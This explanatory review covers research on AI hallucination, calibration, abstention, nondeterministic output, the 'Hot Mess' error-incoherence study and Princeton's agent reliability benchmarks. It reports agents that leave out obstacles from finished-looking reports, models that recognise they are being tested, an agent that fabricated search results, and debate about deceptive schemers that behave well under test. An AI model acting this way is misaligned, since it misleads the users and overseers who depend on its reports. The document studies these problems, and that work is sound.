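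This analysis gives users a rough idea of where to expect errors. A model will seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts mention it, but is much more likely to invent a birthday for someone who appears in a single obituary. However, users often can't judge how often a fact appeared in the training text.

The theory has limits. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's 2024 version has no separate concept of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia lacks, even if it were true. The 2025 version does separate true statements from false ones, but it counts a biography with one wrong detail the same as any other error. The theory also doesn't make hallucination inevitable for a finished product. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would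 never hallucinate.

### Why a right-or-wrong test rewards guessing

After pre-training, developers could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a non-answer, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". For example, a model that guesses a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

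"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing false claims. Several of these benchmarks use a language model as the grader, which may mark a convincing wrong answer as correct.

OpenAI's summary compares two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows follow from its figures:

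| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Share of answers given that are right | 46% | 24% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. It answered 51 more questions in every hundred but got only two more right, so a user would see nearly three times as many false answers, which a table of accuracy scores wouldn't show. The two models differ in more than their readiness to guess, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the way developers scored them.

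OpenAI notes that tests contribute to hallucinations only indirectly. Developers choose training methods that raise test scores, and those methods shape the model. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy on a right-or-wrong test, but they have only indirect evidence that this is why models still guess. Researchers could check this directly by training the same model under two scoring rules and comparing how often each version guesses.

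### Penalties for wrong answers

Their remedy is to write a confidence threshold, t, into the question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for three levels of confidence:

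| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 |

The paper lists the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3. At that threshold, a model with 60% confidence in its answer would lose 0.6 points on average by giving it, so it should abstain. Setting t = 0 gives the usual right-or-wrong scoring.

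Examiners have long used similar penalties, for instance in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues would change earlier proposals for language models by stating the threshold in the instructions and by adding it to the main benchmarks that developers already compete on, including programming tests, instead of building more specialised tests of hallucination.

If the penalty for mistakes is hidden, developers have to pick one level of caution for every use, even though the best level depends on the size of the penalty. If the instructions state the threshold, a single model can do well under any penalty by answering more freely when the penalty is small. A tester can check this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model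 to state a percentage. If a model had it, a user who set t = 0.9 could expect at least nine in ten of its answers to be right.

The rule depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. A model that estimates a 90% chance of being right when the real chance is 60% will answer at t = 0.75 and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Penalties lower the scores of overconfident models, but a model also needs a way to distinguish facts it has learned from ones it is making up.

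### Human feedback and calibration

Pre-trained models can judge fairly well how likely an answer is to be right, at least on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues reprint two graphs that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. Before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, the probability GPT-4 assigned to an option closely matched how often that option was right, but the match was worse afterwards.

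For example, suppose that, given everything a model has learned, option B has a 60% chance of being right, A has 20%, and C and D have 10% each. The pre-training loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 60%. If a developer instead rewards each right answer, the model gets the most reward by always choosing B. It is then right 60% of the time, compared with 42% if it picks options in proportion to their chances (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²). Its accuracy rises, but it now gives B a probability of 100%, which no longer reflects the 40% chance that B is wrong. Rewards based on human ratings similarly push the model towards the answer raters are most likely to prefer.

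The graphs cover one old model and one format, and they don't show how much of the change came from human ratings. But the general finding has wider support. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on human feedback often distorts token probabilities. It also reports that rewards from automatic checks, which developers now use heavily for mathematics and code, worsen calibration because they are all-or-nothing. Hu and colleagues also recount that in the original SimpleQA study, every model's stated confidence was higher than its accuracy justified.

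Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that human feedback and related methods also reduce errors that models pick up from their training text, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Developers therefore have good reason to keep using human feedback, even if the model's probabilities become a worse guide to the errors that remain.

Training models to reason doesn't necessarily help them decline to answer when they should. In 2025, Polina Kirichenko, Mark Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta released AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets with many questions that a model should not answer outright, such as those that have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Across the 20 models they tested, reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects developers had specifically trained the models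 to reason about. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Careful instructions made models decline more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues did not think this gave them a real ability to reason about uncertainty. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different now.

### What has changed since 2025

At least one prominent benchmark now penalises guessing. Artificial Analysis's net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which is equivalent to setting the confidence threshold t at 0.5, although the score is meant to rank models, not to test them at several thresholds. Google's Gemini 4 has a low rate of wrong guesses, which is encouraging but doesn't show that new scoring was the cause.

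Most tests seem to have changed less. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues still described right-or-wrong scoring as the prevailing method and called for benchmark reports to routinely include calibration. They also found that reinforcement learning can teach models to express uncertainty, which reduces overconfident errors but doesn't eliminate them.

The main objection to all these remedies is that they can make a model less useful. Hu and colleagues note that training a model to say "I don't know" may lead it to decline questions it could answer correctly, but training it only on correct answers teaches it to guess. In the SimpleQA comparison, the more cautious model left more than half of the questions unanswered, and it might have guessed some of them correctly.

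When a model withholds a guess, the loss is greatest for people who could easily have checked it. For instance, a programmer who can run a suggested fix against tests may be happy to try one with a 60% chance of working. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty for a mistake would reflect the harm it would do, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the question, the application and the user. They also accept that "I don't know" is a crude response. A model can leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the user meant or hedge its answer, and none of these fits neatly into the categories of right, wrong and "I don't know".

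Learning more can make it harder for a model to decline to answer. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a small model that has learned no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", while a model that has learned some has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

### When a search finds nothing

Developers can also let a model look facts up. This reduces hallucinations, but on a right-or-wrong test the model still scores best by guessing when the search fails. That failure can be hard to notice, because search tools return the closest passages they have even if none contains the answer.

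Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested how AI agents respond when a search tool reports that it has no answer. Seven agents worked on 557 questions by searching a collection of 21 million passages, both with and without the passages they needed. When those passages were missing, a one-sentence refusal from the tool raised the average share of questions that two Qwen3 models refused to answer from 23% to 97%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share rose from 28% to 57%. Wrong answers fell by almost the same amount, so the agents were mostly declining questions they would otherwise have answered wrongly.

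The more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, by contrast, declined only 2 percentage points more often and answered from memory. An instruction from the developer at the start of the conversation raised the rate at which they declined by 16 points. Their answers weren't necessarily guesses, since the facts were missing only from the search collection and a large model may well have learned them in training. But a user who thinks an answer comes from a document needs to know when it doesn't. Another agent, Search-R1, ignored the refusal and made up search results.

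These gains came from a tool that always identified when the passage was missing. Detectors that had to infer this did much worse. Selvendran concludes that, for agents that obey the refusal, the remaining difficulty is building a search tool that can detect when it has failed to find the passage.

### Obstacles that agents do not report

An agent that carries out a long task can hide a failure in another way. If a file it needs is missing, it may work around the gap and hand over a report that looks finished but doesn't mention the missing file. Stopping to report the problem is the agent's equivalent of saying "I don't know".

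OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models were more likely than their predecessor to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI's safety report for the same models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "Blocker Deception". According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other tests of whether the models behave as intended.

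Grading could encourage such omissions, as it encourages guessing, if an agent scores higher for submitting a report that looks complete than for admitting a problem, though this explanation has not been established. Unlike the model in the birthday example, which invents a date because it lacks the fact, these agents had already run into the obstacle they left out. Better calibration would not be enough to fix this, because it concerns how likely an answer is to be right, and the missing information is about what happened during the task.

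OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. People who use the models through other software may not have those instructions. The tests may also understate the problem, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time. Until agents report obstacles reliably, a user who wants to know whether a file was missing has to check the record of the agent's actions rather than its closing summary.

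## Variation between repeated attempts: the 2026 Hot Mess study

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the same birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. A user who asks more than once can see that such answers are guesses. If the model had given the same wrong date each time, asking again would have made the user more confident in it. People can therefore catch a model's errors more or less easily depending partly on whether the errors change between attempts.

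*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) measured how much of a model's error changes between attempts and how much stays the same. It found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer. The paper infers that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal, but its evidence supports this only weakly.

### Why the same question can get different answers

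Most of the variation is deliberate and comes from sampling, the random draw that picks each token, but the output can vary even at temperature zero. The AI company Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

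The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because the computer rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. One user's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

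These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely, because a change in the last digit can put a different token first, and the model then continues from a different text. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, since Queens is part of New York City, but the effect can be more serious in reasoning models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy.

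### Making the output repeatable

Developers can remove this effect by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size. When Thinking Machines did so, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. The change also slowed generation, and a smaller Qwen3 model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to write 1,000 short texts. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

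One user's request for a repeatable answer can also slow down everyone else. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single such request forced the whole batch through the slower arithmetic and cut the server's output by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests this may be why developers mostly reserve repeatable output for debugging and verification. It proposes generating all text the fast way, then checking only the text that must be repeatable and redoing it if necessary.

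Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores that models gave each possible next token under such changes. They tested four set-ups of SGLang and vLLM, a similar program, that were meant to be repeatable. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four gave exactly the same scores every time. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four produced some mismatches in every type of test. A mismatch doesn't necessarily change the text, since the same token may still score highest. Qin and colleagues' own system, which comes with a machine-checked proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons but runs more slowly than the ordinary modes.

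Repeatable output lets an investigator reproduce a failure, but it doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. If a model would otherwise give several different answers to a question, a repeatable system returns the same one every time, and that one may be wrong. The user also no longer sees the answer change between attempts, which would have been a warning.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

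Hägele and colleagues did their research in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They started from a standard formula in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues took one trained model and gave it the same question many times. They define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

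error-incoherence = total variance over all questions / total error over all questions

It runs from 0, when a model makes the same errors on every attempt, to 1, when all of the error comes from scatter.

Suppose two models each get 20% of answers wrong, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0:

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong on one question in five, always right on the others | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
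| Wrong on a fifth of attempts at every question | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

The consistent model scores 0 on every attempt at the question it fails, so its squared bias is 1 on that question and averages 0.2 over the five questions. Its variance is zero. The inconsistent model averages 0.8 on every question, 0.2 short of a perfect score, so its squared bias is 0.04. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

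A model can have low error-incoherence and still be unpredictable to its user. The length-limited adder, which fails only on long numbers, has an error-incoherence of 0, and its user can avoid every error by keeping to short numbers. A model that always fails on the same arbitrary fifth of questions also scores 0, but its user can't tell which fifth that is. Error-incoherence shows whether asking again would expose an error, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted the error from the question.

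### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all available by mid-2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also fixed bugs in real software for SWE-bench, which checks the code with small automatic tests, and answered questions such as whether they would object to being disconnected.

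Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten sets of worked examples before each question and drew three answers with each, so some of the variance comes from changes in the prompt. The main multiple-choice results use a version of the formula that compares probabilities, but a version based on squared error gave the same pattern.

On every type of task, error-incoherence was higher on questions that took the models more reasoning or more actions. To check whether this was just because those questions were harder, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors were much less consistent in the longer half. Runs with more actions on SWE-bench showed the same pattern.

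The main result doesn't follow simply from models making more mistakes on harder tasks, although a commenter on the forum LessWrong called it obvious for that reason. More mistakes don't necessarily raise the share of error that comes from variance. If the inconsistent model in the table failed on 40% of attempts at every question instead of 20%, its error-incoherence would fall from 0.8 to 0.6.

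*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, also posted on LessWrong, raises a stronger objection. A short argument may justify only one or two of a question's options, while a long one can make more of them look plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions themselves, even if the models had no tendency to lose track of the problem. Comparing attempts at the same question can't rule this out.

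Accuracy was lower on questions the models reasoned about for longer, so a long wait may be a useful sign that the answer needs checking, whatever the cause. Different models also tended to reason longest on the same questions. GPQA's human difficulty labels gave little indication of how long a model would take, another case of difficulty discordance. Length is much less informative when comparing two attempts at the same question, since the longer attempt was about as likely to be right as the shorter one.

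By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget, which tells them to reason for longer, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think the larger budget may help models correct their mistakes, but the companies don't publish how these budgets work.

### The effect of model size

To study the effect of model size, the researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model spent on them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, because variance shrank more slowly than bias there, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence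 better than model size did.

The results were clearer in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. Larger models ended up closer to the right point on average, but their paths remained comparatively unsteady. The largest of these models had about 5 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest Qwen3 model in the study.

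The study also includes a survey that one of its co-authors had published as part of a "hot mess theory" of intelligence (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well their behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey records eleven people's impressions of behaviour in general, whereas error-incoherence concerns only how mistakes vary between attempts.

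### Averaging over several attempts

If errors vary from one attempt to the next, combining several attempts should cancel some of them out. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities it gave to each option. Variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts they averaged, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. For the inconsistent model with 20% error, the formula gives:

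| Attempts averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

A user who needs a single answer would more likely take the most common one. If the inconsistent model answers five times, the majority answer is right about 94% of the time. Voting doesn't help the consistent model, because it repeats the same error on each attempt. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, the majority answer from five attempts is right 32% of the time.

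Agreement between repeated attempts is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it looks, because the model may be making the same mistake each time. If a question has only one right answer, disagreement shows that at least one attempt is wrong. Each extra attempt also takes time and costs money.

Averaging is harder to apply to an agent. A user can ask for the capital of a country five times and compare the answers, but an agent that has deleted a database can't go back and try again. Hägele and colleagues accept that this makes averaging impractical for many real-world tasks. It could still work if the agent makes each attempt in a separate copy of the project, and a person or an automatic test chooses one before any changes take effect.

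### Industrial accidents or a wrong goal?

Many researchers worry that a very capable AI might competently pursue a goal that nobody intended. Such a system would repeatedly make the same kind of "error", which would show up as bias. Hägele and colleagues infer from their results that this kind of failure is less likely than inconsistent failure. In their blog post, they illustrate inconsistent failure with an imagined AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

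The Hot Mess study gives two reasons to expect inconsistency. Small deviations can build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them, and a language model doesn't pursue goals consistently unless developers train it to. The argument for the second reason is that systems that optimise for a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. RobertM, in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, replied with a point from Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. Developers produce those routinely, because training doesn't pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein accepted Claude's point but answered that every such property takes work. That leaves open whether training will produce consistent pursuit of a goal before it produces the right goal.

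RobertM's most important objection is that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can be high in a model that rarely fails, and it can rise while both kinds of error fall. If the inconsistent model improved from failing on 20% of attempts at every question to failing on 5%, its squared bias would fall from 0.04 to 0.0025 and its variance from 0.16 to 0.0475. Error-incoherence would rise from 0.8 to 0.95, although the model would make only a quarter as many mistakes. A rising ratio therefore means that variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error, and is not evidence that accidents will become more common.

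Sohl-Dickstein replied that a high ratio would still be good news about a powerful model, because any unintended goal it pursued would change between attempts and over time. This is some comfort if the danger comes from a long plan that many copies of a model would have to carry out together, but less so if a single bad action can do great harm.

RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about the effect of model size. RobertM argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were either more consistent in their errors or no different. Sohl-Dickstein finds a clear link between intelligence and error-incoherence in two of three settings, the survey and the artificial task, but the language models gave mixed results. Sohl-Dickstein also expects measurements on small systems to forecast the behaviour of superintelligent ones better than thought experiments do, as they have for a model's overall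 loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that such measurements are much less reliable for forecasting specific abilities.

An even bigger problem for the inference is that the tasks don't closely resemble the cases people fear. To measure bias, researchers need to know the right answer, so most of the study relies on multiple-choice questions and automatic tests. Hägele and colleagues believe that, on these tasks, the models were trained towards the intended goals. They warn that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, the resulting bias could dominate as the model improves. For instance, a model that learned to please users instead of informing them might do so very consistently. The study therefore can't show how often this kind of failure would occur.

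The study also can't rule out a model that hides a wrong goal. RobertM says it assumes there are no such "deceptive schemers". Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer would count as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. That is true if researchers can observe the outcome, but a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would show no such bias in the results.

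One commenter defended a more modest version of the inference. If a system were very capable but had the wrong goal, its failures should be consistent, so inconsistent failures count slightly against that possibility. The commenter called this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems fair. One co-author conceded in the same discussion that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for a hastily written blog post, which the researchers revised. They also replaced "incoherence" with the narrower "error-incoherence" in the paper, because readers had taken the original word to mean muddled reasoning in general.

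Even if most failures turn out to be accidents, the measure doesn't identify their causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of an early instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or have learned the wrong priorities. It proposes repeating the instruction just before the critical decision, then letting the agent ask for more information, and seeing which failures disappear. The post reports no results, but the distinction matters for preventing failures, because a reminder won't help an agent that never had the information.

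Inconsistent failures also make testing harder. If an agent takes a disastrous action in one run out of 100, there is a 74% chance that 30 test runs will all go well. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 attempts were enough for stable averages over a whole set of questions, but not necessarily for any single question. Rabanser and colleagues' consistency scores for agents also depend on repeated runs. Thirty clean test runs are weak protection against actions that nobody can undo, so an overseer would do better to require approval before the agent takes them.

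## Repeated runs of AI agents: Princeton's reliability tests

An AI agent might give one airline customer a refund and refuse another who made the same request under the same policy. Even if the agent has a high success rate overall, neither customer could have known what to expect. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested how often agents behave this way, as part of a wider attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They posted a first version of their paper in February 2026 and a final version, with newer models, later that year. They found that agents had become much more accurate in two years but only a little more reliable, though the size of that gap depends partly on how they score reliability.

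### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft, nuclear plants and railways don't judge a system by its average performance alone. Rabanser and colleagues compared the standards in these industries and found four concerns that kept coming up:

| Dimension | Question | Example from safety engineering | What the Princeton group measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when someone repeats a task? | Flight-critical software must run deterministically | Success or failure in repeated runs, the actions taken, and the cost |
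| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Manufacturers test aircraft sensors in extreme heat, cold and vibration | Accuracy after faults, format changes and rewordings, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How bad are the failures? | Aviation aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how seriously |

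In this scheme, predictability means only how well the agent forecasts its own failures. Predictability for the user is broader, since a user can also learn from an agent's record whether it repeats its successes and handles rewordings of the same task.

Engineers usually define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues accept that their scores don't provide this. There is no agreement on whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by unsafe means, and nobody can list in advance all the websites, tools and requests an agent will meet. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, specified operating conditions and evidence from the exact system in use. If a developer changes the prompt,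 a tool or the model, the old evidence may no longer apply. The Princeton scores are therefore more useful for comparing agents on the same tests than for estimating how often one will fail in a particular company.

### The agents and the tests

The final study covers 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Each ran inside software that let it use tools.

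The agents worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The researchers used 165 GAIA questions that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. People usually get more than 90% of GAIA's questions right. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers by changing bookings and issuing refunds, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* explains that some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. An agent that correctly and confidently refused would have looked overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks improved almost every agent's predictability score.

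Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so that most of the remaining variation came from effects such as rounding rather than random sampling. They also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users type. In other runs they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors, or changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. The researchers then used GPT-4o to check the records of the runs for broken rules.

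### How the consistency score works

Outcome consistency measures how far repeated runs of one task all succeed or all fail. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

outcome consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The researchers calculate this for each task and average the scores. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs on a task has p = 0.8 and scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

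The February version used a different formula, and four readers independently pointed out that it was wrong. It divided an estimate of the variance that was too large for this purpose by p(1 − p). With five runs, the ratio came to 1.25 whenever the results were mixed, so the score came out at −0.25 and the program rounded it up to zero:

| Successes in five runs | Original score | Corrected score |
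|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The original score was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. That share is meaningful, but it treats an agent that fails once in five runs the same as one that succeeds about half the time. The older figures made agents look less consistent than the corrected ones do. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the February results, gave a range of 30% to 75%. The range is 0.55 to 0.87 with the corrected formula and the newer models.

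When a model improves from failing on 20% of attempts at every question to failing on 5%, error-incoherence, the measure in the Hot Mess study, can get worse. Outcome consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.81, which makes it the more helpful measure for someone deciding whether to use an agent.

Testing agents five times per task makes them look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 for consistency, but it will sometimes succeed in four or five of the five runs by luck, so its average score is 0.2. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a 59% chance of passing all five runs of a given task, and a tester would then record perfect consistency for that task.

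### Succeeding several times in a row

A business that uses an agent for the same job every day needs it to succeed every time. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that k runs in a row all succeed is p to the power k:

| Success rate per run | At least one success in ten runs | Ten successes in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 11% |
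| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 90% |

Researchers call the first kind of result pass@k and the second pass∧k. Pass@k is the right measure when someone can try repeatedly and keep the best result, as a programmer can with code that has to pass a test, and pass∧k is right when every run takes effect.

Failures aren't spread evenly over tasks. The software company Sierra, which released τ-bench in June 2024, reported that agents based on models such as GPT-4 succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and on about 25% when they had to succeed eight times in a row. If every task had had the same 50% chance of success, the second figure would have been 0.4%. Those agents must therefore have succeeded nearly every time on a sizeable group of tasks. A user who could identify those tasks in advance could have safely used an agent for them, even if it failed most of the benchmark.

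This is why Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted to the American standards agency, asks testers to publish results for each task and each run. Those results would show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time.

### Accuracy and reliability over two years

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, averages each agent's scores over the two benchmarks. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Newer models were much more accurate on both benchmarks, but their reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, the February version showed accuracy on GAIA rising by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, though these figures predate both the corrected formula and the newest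 models.

Accuracy and reliability scores aren't directly comparable. An agent that fails every task on every run scores 0 for accuracy but 1 for outcome consistency, so a weak agent can start with a fairly high reliability score and have less room to improve. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that reliability may be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their February data continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

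Three models show how the separate scores changed on τ-bench. The figures come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
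| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| No rule broken | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy almost quadrupled between the first model and the last, but outcome consistency rose by only 0.07. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers report safety separately so that a good average can't hide serious failures.

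Results also depend heavily on the kind of task. Princeton University's *Agent: GPT-5.5* gives the model a combined consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because a booking system allows only a limited set of actions, while a question that needs the open web gives the agent many more ways to go wrong.

### Small models and consistent failure

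Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Part of the reason may simply be that the formula for outcome consistency gives the same score for failing every time as for succeeding every time, and weak models fail often. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in only a fifth of its τ-bench runs, so most of its consistency must have come from repeated failure. Of the 15 agents on the dashboard, the least accurate has the fifth-highest outcome consistency but is the least consistent in the actions it takes and their order.

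Consistent failure has some value, because users soon learn which tasks not to give the agent. But a high consistency score alone doesn't show whether the agent is worth using.

The researchers also compared the steps agents took. Across runs of the same task, agents chose similar types of action but took them in different orders, which the researchers describe as a "what but not when" pattern. Some of the gap between the two kinds of consistency comes from how they are measured, because any change in the types of action also changes the sequence. The order can still matter to an overseer. For example, an agent might charge a customer's card before checking the stock in one run and after checking it in another. If it is interrupted between the two steps, the customer will have been charged only in the first run.

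### Calibration improved more than discrimination

Recent models' stated confidence was much closer to their actual success rate than older models' was. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for this deliberately, but say they can't confirm it.

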